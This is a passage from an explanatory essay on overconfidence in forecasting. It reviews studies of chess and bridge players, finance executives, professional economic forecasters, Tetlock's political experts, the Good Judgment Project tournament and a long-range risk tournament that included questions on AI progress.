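Researchers have not settled on any of these explanations, and feedback has had mixed results in medicine. In another study, of 56 pediatricians at different stages of training, those with more training were better calibrated about whether a chest X-ray would show pneumonia. Calibration did not improve steadily with training for throat cultures, although they also give a definite answer. In a later study led by Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland, practitioners still often overestimated the chance of disease for several conditions, including pneumonia and breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*.

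### Chess players and their ratings

Chess players cannot complain of poor feedback. Most chess organisations use some form of the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when they do worse. The difference between two ratings gives the share of points each player should expect, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400)).

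Equally rated players should each expect 50%. The ratings predict results well, and they appear beside players' names at tournaments.

Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players aged 5 to 88 from 22 countries. They had played in tournaments for 18.8 years on average. The players gave their official rating, then the rating they thought would reflect their true current ability. They generally knew their official rating (Young, 2025). About 29% thought it was accurate, 14% thought it was too high, and the rest, more than half, thought it was too low. On average, players put their ability 89 points above their rating. Under the rating formula, a player who is 89 points stronger than an opponent should expect to score 62.5% of the points in their games.

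The players gave similar answers when asked about games instead of ratings. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, players with average ratings expected to win six games out of ten against someone with the same rating. Weaker players expected to win even more, while the top-rated players were realistic. In APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, Patrick Heck, the study's lead author, said he "would not feel good" about facing an opponent rated 89 points above him.

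This is overestimation, and it is also a form of overplacement, because a chess rating has meaning only in comparison with other players. The players overrated their own strength, which shifted all their predictions about their own games in the same direction. A player who makes this mistake could still give perfectly calibrated forecasts for games between other people. Testing for overprecision would require asking players how sure they were of the rating they claimed.

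### Were they really underrated?

Players who have improved since their last few tournaments can reasonably think they are underrated, because their ratings will be too low until their results catch up. But the players' answers can't all be explained this way. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so if every player were underrated by 89 points, equally rated opponents would still be equal. Two such opponents who each expect 62.5% of the points expect 125% in total, so they can't both be right.

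It could still be true of the people who answered the survey. The researchers recruited some of them through a chess-training app, and people who use one may be improving faster than their opponents. If so, their ratings should have risen. In a common version of the system, a player's rating changes after each game by 20 times the difference between their actual and expected result. A player whose rating was 89 points too low would make up about half the gap in 25 games against opponents with the same official rating.

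A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed. Young puts the figure at about 8% at both six and twelve months. This is a strict test, since a player who claimed 89 extra points and gained 60 would count as a failure despite being mostly right. Still, the result makes it very unlikely that most of them had judged their strength correctly. Expecting to improve would not justify their claims, because the question was about their ability at the time, and most of them did not improve enough anyway.

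Regression to the mean could explain some of the difference between weak and strong players, since recent bad luck will have lowered some of the lowest ratings. But good luck raises other ratings, so regression to the mean can't easily explain an average gap of 89 points.

### Doing better this time

A chess rating measures how well players have performed, but not how accurately they judge their own ability. A loss can be due to tiredness or one silly move, and a player can blame such things for years and still believe their "true" ability is higher. Nobody shows them how often they expected to beat an equal opponent and how often they did. This lack of feedback might explain why chess players differ from weather forecasters, but Simons (2013) gave bridge players that kind of feedback in *Unskilled and optimistic*, and the results cast doubt on this explanation.

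Simons, who later worked on the chess study, asked members of a local bridge club to predict their results before each session over two months. After each session, they learned their results and how accurate their predictions had been. They knew how they ranked against the other members and remembered their past results without bias. They still predicted better results than they got, especially the weaker players, and the feedback did not eliminate this overconfidence. Simons also describes a 2010 study in which chess and poker players expected higher tournament scores than they achieved, and a 2011 study in which football fans overrated their team's chances every week of the season.

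Feedback helped the people who judged word pairs, and professional forecasters predict rain very accurately. Young's suggestion that better feedback may do little for doctors or investors if overconfidence is such a deep-seated bias therefore goes further than the evidence. Simons's players were predicting their own success, which people may judge more by what they hope to achieve than by what they usually achieve. The Warsaw amateurs showed no sign of such hope when they judged a single contract, perhaps because they had their thirteen cards and the auction to go on. Before a whole evening of bridge, players have only their past results to go on and can easily believe that they will do better this time.

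## Economic and political forecasts

A person who predicts share prices a year ahead has to wait a year to find out whether each prediction was right. At one prediction a year, it would take a century to collect as many results as a weather forecaster gets in a few months. By Kahneman and Klein's standards, people who forecast the economy or politics that far ahead have little chance to learn how much to trust their own predictions. They have mostly been too sure. Both economists and well-informed amateurs have done much better when forecasting weeks or months ahead.

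### Executives and the stock market

Between June 2001 and March 2011, Duke University surveyed American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter. The executives predicted the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. If these estimates were accurate, the return would fall between the two figures 80% of the time. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey reported in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013) that it did so for only 36% of 13,346 forecasts.

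The executives' ranges were too narrow, an error called overprecision. Returns fell below the ranges 31% of the time and above them 33% of the time, so excessive optimism alone doesn't explain the misses. The average range ran from a loss of 2.7% to a gain of 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns ran from a loss of 13.4% to a gain of 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. If returns follow a bell curve with that spread, a 14.5-point range centered on the average will contain the result 34% of the time, so the narrow width alone is enough to explain why only 36% of returns fell within the executives' ranges.

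Ben-David and colleagues found no relation between the returns that executives predicted and the returns that followed, so knowledge of the coming year doesn't seem to explain why their ranges were narrower than history suggests. The ranges were too narrow even for the calm markets of 2003 to 2006, when only 59% contained the result. Executives did worst in quarters when option prices showed that traders expected unusually large swings. They lowered their worst-case figures in those quarters, but not by enough, and only 23% of their ranges contained the result.

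This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, and the years covered by consecutive surveys overlapped, so the study covers only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. After allowing for the overlap, the researchers put the standard error of the 36% at about 8 points, so the figure is still far below 80%. A study of Japanese chief executives over nearly the same period also found that 36% of their ranges contained the result. Only 5% to 8% of the American executives replied to a typical survey, though the researchers found no sign that the overconfident ones were more likely to reply.

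Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the executives' narrow ranges. The researchers asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year, and 54% of the executives came within a year of the correct answer, 20. Those who missed by more did not give narrower ranges for the stock market. But executives who gave unusually narrow ranges in one survey tended to do so again in later ones, and they were also too sure about their own companies' projects. Their companies invested and borrowed more, although the study can't show that overconfidence was the reason.

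### People who forecast for a living

Each quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters questions about 40 people who forecast the American economy as part of their jobs. For some questions, they divide a total probability of 100% among ranges, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%.

Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts going back to 1968. On average, forecasters were 53% sure that they had picked the right range, but they were right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% sure, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024) reports that Campbell and Moore explored one half of the data and checked their findings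 on the other half, which makes it less likely that the patterns were due to chance. They found little sign of general optimism. In a blog post about the study, Gaskell reports that more experienced forecasters were right more often but were also more confident, so they were still overconfident.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied the same survey from 1982 to 2022 and reached a milder conclusion. They compared each forecaster's errors with her stated uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and growth turns out to be 0.5%. Her squared error is 4 and her stated variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1, so the ratio is 4. If forecasters state their uncertainty accurately, the ratio should average 1 across many forecasts.

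In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Marco Del Negro reports that when forecasters looked one to two years ahead, their squared errors averaged 2 to 4 times what their stated uncertainty implied. Typical errors were therefore about 1.4 to 2 times as large as implied. If errors follow a bell curve, the forecasters' 80% ranges would contain the result between 48% and 64% of the time, which is poor but better than the executives' results. For forecasts less than a year ahead, squared errors were smaller on average than implied, so the forecasters were, if anything, too cautious.

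These estimates have wide margins of error because the same few events, such as a financial crisis or a pandemic, tend to surprise forecasters. For growth, the ratio is clearly above 1 only for forecasts made more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margins include 1 however far ahead the forecast is made, so the data do not rule out good calibration. Leaving out the pandemic preserves the overall pattern but changes how overconfident the long-range forecasts appear.

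The two studies are hard to reconcile. A forecaster might give a 53% chance to a range one percentage point wide, with her uncertainty following a bell curve centred on that range. If her typical error is really twice what she thinks, the result will fall inside the range 28% of the time. For that figure to drop to 23%, her typical error would have to be about two and a half times what she thinks, a larger ratio than the New York economists found even for the longest forecasts.

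Part of the difference may come from rounding. Forecasters usually give round numbers and often put zero probability on several ranges, so someone who thinks a recession has a 2% chance may write 0. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022) allowed for this rounding in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, the technical paper behind the New York results. They found about half as much overconfidence in long-range forecasts as they did with the usual method, which takes the zeros literally. Campbell and Moore's data also start in 1968, so they include the 1970s, when inflation was harder to predict. And people who pick the largest of several rough probabilities will tend to pick one that is too high, just as writing errors can make a quiz-taker look overconfident.

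However, rounding does not adequately explain the errors in the forecasts of 100%. A forecaster who writes "100%" when she means 95% should be wrong one time in twenty, but these forecasts were wrong one time in three.

### This year and next year

Forecasters' success at short range is less impressive than it sounds, because the survey asks about growth over a whole calendar year. By the last survey of the year, forecasters have already seen official figures for the first three quarters, so they know most of the answer.

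A harder test is whether forecasters can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Some regularly put the uncertainty of their forecast for next year's growth at a standard deviation below 1 percentage point, while others often put it above 2. If their confidence were any guide to their accuracy, the first group should make smaller errors, and each forecaster should make smaller errors in years when they feel surer.

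Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024) reports that, for growth more than a year ahead, how uncertain forecasters said they were had no relationship to how wrong they turned out to be. For inflation the relationship was weak, as forecasters who stated 50% more uncertainty made errors only about 8% to 22% larger. Within three quarters of the end of the year being forecast, stated uncertainty and actual errors rose and fell roughly together. The article concludes that forecasters can't foresee turbulent times but can usually recognise when they are in one. Their average uncertainty did not rise before recessions, except the pandemic one.

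Even the short-range link between forecasters' uncertainty and their errors depends on how one measures error. Forecasters give a single best guess as well as probabilities. Bassetti and colleagues found the link when they measured errors from the average implied by each forecaster's probabilities, but not when they measured them from the best guess. At short range, the best guesses were also more accurate than the averages. Forecasters may update their best guess carefully and give less thought to the probabilities, in which case the survey is an imperfect record of how sure they feel.

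### Trusting one's own information

*Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) suggests that forecasters are too sure because they overrate their private information, such as their own models or conversations with clients. The survey form shows everyone the latest official figures, and the previous round shows what each forecaster had expected them to be. The researchers used this to work out how much of each change in a forecast came from public news, and treated most of the rest as a response to private information. Forecasters reacted too strongly to this information and stuck too closely to their earlier forecasts, which contained older private information. The researchers estimate that forecasters think their private information is two to five times as precise as it is, measured by the typical size of its errors.

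Suppose a forecaster can predict next year's growth from public figures with a typical error of 1 percentage point. Her clients' views give her a second, independent estimate with a typical error of 2 points, but she believes it is as accurate as the first. She gives the two equal weight and expects a typical error of 0.7 points, but it will actually be 1.1 points, which is worse than if she had ignored her clients. Her squared errors will average 2.5 times the variance she states, which is within the range that the New York economists found for long-range forecasts. If she knew how inaccurate her clients' views were, she would give them a fifth of the weight, and her typical error would fall to 0.9 points.

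If the explanation is right, forecasters should also do better using everyone's private information than only their own, because the errors in it partly cancel. Adam and colleagues tested this and found it was true. This is one reason the average of many forecasts tends to be more accurate than a typical forecast, even when all the forecasters are too sure of themselves. Averaging does not help with events that no forecaster expected.

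### Reasons to sound certain

People who publish forecasts may also sound surer than they feel. In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that professional forecasters change their predictions too much when they revise them. Broer and Kohlhas point out that this fits either real overconfidence or deliberate strategy, since a forecaster can become famous by taking an unusual position that proves right, but not by staying close to the average. The Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't publish names, so nobody becomes famous through it, but its participants may well submit the same numbers they give their clients.

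Clients can rarely check a forecaster's record, so they judge by other signs. An honest range with an 80% chance of containing next year's stock market return would run from a loss of about 13% to a gain of about 29%. An adviser who gave this range might seem to know nothing, while a rival who predicted a gain of 8% would seem well informed, although neither knows what will happen. Gardner, in *Clear, confident and wrong*, describes an expert who thought the second half of 2008 would be fabulous. He also cites a researcher at the International Monetary Fund who said that forecasters have almost always failed to predict recessions.

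Some forecasters are under pressure to be vague instead. Formal intelligence reports rarely contain numerical probabilities. Moore, Swift and colleagues suggest in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017) that analysts who expect blame when things go wrong may avoid forecasts that are clear enough to score. An expert can satisfy both pressures by sounding certain about something vague, such as "the regime's days are numbered", which can't be proved wrong because it sets no deadline.

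### Tetlock's experts

In the late 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking almost 300 experts, including political scientists and economists, for forecasts he could check. He asked about elections, wars, economic growth and similar matters, often several years ahead, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically gave a probability for each of three possibilities, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

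The experts did little better than someone who gave every possibility the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. They predicted no more accurately in their own specialities than educated outsiders did. They were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average, according to Moore and colleagues, who include Tetlock. Experts making long-range forecasts in their own field were overconfident by more than 20 points, compared with only about 3 for those making short-range forecasts outside it. The two groups differ in both expertise and time span, so this comparison alone can't show which matters more. In the economic survey, the same people were too sure about next year but not about the current one, which suggests that time span matters a good deal.

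Tetlock also gave the experts a questionnaire about how they thought and sorted them into foxes and hedgehogs, after an old saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explained events with a single large theory, such as the power of free markets or the weakness of multi-ethnic states, and applied it confidently to new cases. Foxes drew on several ideas, noticed exceptions and changed their minds more readily. The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did worst when they made long-range forecasts about their own subject. They seem to have used their knowledge to fit more facts into their theory, as Dana's interviewers fitted random answers into an impression of a person.

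Experts who often appeared in the media were more overconfident than those who didn't. The study didn't assign experts to a thinking style or a television career, so it can't show that either one causes bad forecasts. Producers may prefer to book people with one big theory because they can tell a clear story. If so, the experts the public hears most often will be surer than average without being more accurate.

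When their forecasts failed, many of the experts said that they had been almost right, or that the event would still happen later. Such excuses are sometimes true, but an expert who always accepts them will learn very little from being wrong.

### A tournament with scores

Tetlock's experts had little practice with probabilities, no training in using them, and slow, often ambiguous feedback. From 2011, he and his colleagues were able to give forecasters practice, training, and faster, clearer feedback. A research agency for the American intelligence services paid five teams of researchers to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead after two years that the agency stopped funding the others.

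Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions in the project's first three years. The participants were volunteers with a median age of 35. About 83% were men and 26% had doctorates. They received $150 or $250 a year if they stayed to the end and made at least 25 forecasts, yet most spent several hours a week following the news and looking things up. Typical questions were whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, and whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope. The agency tried to leave out questions whose answer was more than 90% certain.

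For each forecast, the researchers took the outcome the person thought most likely and compared its stated probability with how often such outcomes happened. On average, people were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by about 2 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives the figure as 3.

The project had assigned people at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not.

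| Group | Average confidence | Right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Participants completed the one-hour online training before making any forecasts. They were taught to begin with the outside view, by asking how often similar events have happened before. For example, if 15% of comparable leaders lose power in a given year, the chance that a particular leader will lose power in the next four months is about 5%, before considering anything special about the case. Someone who starts from a vivid newspaper story about protests may never think of that figure. Participants were also advised to average several opinions, including different estimates of their own, and to use statistical models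 if they knew how. They were warned about both overconfidence and excessive caution. Finally, they took a quiz in which they stated their confidence in each answer and then learned how many they had got right.

This hour of training roughly halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, mostly by making them less confident, and the benefit lasted all year. Calibration training in the laboratory had carried over less reliably to other tasks. The forecasters received scores throughout the year, which may have helped them remember the lessons, but the experiment can't show which part of the training helped.

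Teams mainly improved accuracy, but groups can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, especially if members defer to whoever sounds surest. These teams had advantages that committees usually lack. Their members were strangers who never had to meet or agree on a single forecast, and the researchers encouraged them to give reasons and challenge one another.

As each question's closing date approached, the forecasters' confidence also rose at about the same rate as their accuracy. The clinicians in Oskamp's study, by contrast, grew more confident with each instalment of a case history but hardly more accurate. The forecasters' new information was better, and some of it came just from the passing of time. If an event has to happen by 30 September and hasn't happened by the 25th, "no" has become a safer answer.

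### Certain forecasts and early bets

Even these forecasters were unreliable when they felt certain. They gave one outcome a 100% chance in 7.8% of their forecasts, and those outcomes happened only 84% of the time. Outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened more often, 90% of the time. The worst of these forecasts came soon after a question opened, when people knew least.

Moore and colleagues compare making such forecasts to swinging for a home run in baseball. The project publicly ranked people by their average Brier scores, and a ranking can reward boldness even when the score rewards honesty. Someone who thinks an outcome is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if he says so, and a worse score of 0.30 if he says 100%. But the bold forecast gives him a 70% chance of a perfect score of 0, while the honest forecast would score 0.09 if the outcome happened. If he cares only about finishing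 first in a large field, the bold forecast may be the better choice.

Forecasters who rated their own knowledge of a question highly were not much more accurate or better calibrated than the rest. In the second year, forecasters compared their knowledge with that of other people answering the same question, and on average placed themselves below the middle. Unlike the chess players, who overrated their strength relative to others, they underrated their relative knowledge, though they were still slightly too sure of their forecasts.

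### What the tournament can be compared with

Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 points and the tournament's forecasters by only 1 or 2, but scoring and training may not explain the gap, because the two studies differ in several other ways. Questions in the tournament stayed open for 114 days on average, and people could change their forecasts at any time, whereas Tetlock's experts often had to look years ahead. Moore and colleagues report that the forecasters' Brier score in the last week of a question was 0.14, close to the 0.13 that meteorologists achieved for the next day's rain, but many of the questions must have been nearly settled by then.

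The volunteers were also different people, with no reputation to protect or theory to promote. They chose which questions to answer, and the average person answered 65 of the 344. People working alone who skipped a question received the median score of the others in their group, so they had reason to skip questions on which they expected to do worse than most. This probably removed some poor forecasts. But the analysis also left out the project's best performers in the second and third years, which should have made the results look worse.

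The half a million forecasts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 344 questions. If nearly everyone tends to be right or wrong together on each question, luck could easily raise or lower the share of right answers by 5 points. The overall gap of 2 points is therefore compatible with no overconfidence or with a moderate amount. The differences between the four groups are more trustworthy, because all the groups forecast the same events.

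The forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first, so the results don't show that feedback made them well calibrated. Even those who worked alone without training were overconfident by only 4 points. Much of this good calibration may come from knowing that someone will score the forecast and from having to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes.

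### Looking further ahead

Few tournaments have asked about events several years away, and most of their questions are still open. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to discuss long-term dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Some were specialists in these subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. Those 38 covered subjects including renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and progress in AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

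The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall. But both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would advance. Longterm Wiki reports that on the AI questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and specialists 24.6%.

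A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 10% event happen, so several such surprises are stronger evidence of error if the events were unrelated. If three unrelated events with a 10% chance all happen, the forecaster was almost certainly wrong about the probabilities, because they implied a one-in-a-thousand chance of that result. If all three depend on how fast one technology improves, the chance may be closer to one in ten. The misses on AI are therefore more like one large mistake than several small ones. Still, people with excellent records on questions lasting a few months made that mistake with considerable confidence, and to a greater degree than the specialists did.

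Forecasts on the remaining questions, whose answers aren't yet known, are harder to judge. According to Longterm Wiki, the typical superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the typical specialist put it at 3%, about eight times as high. The two groups debated for months, with rewards for persuading the other side, but their estimates hardly moved closer. They did equally well on the 38 questions with known answers, so those results give little reason to prefer either estimate.
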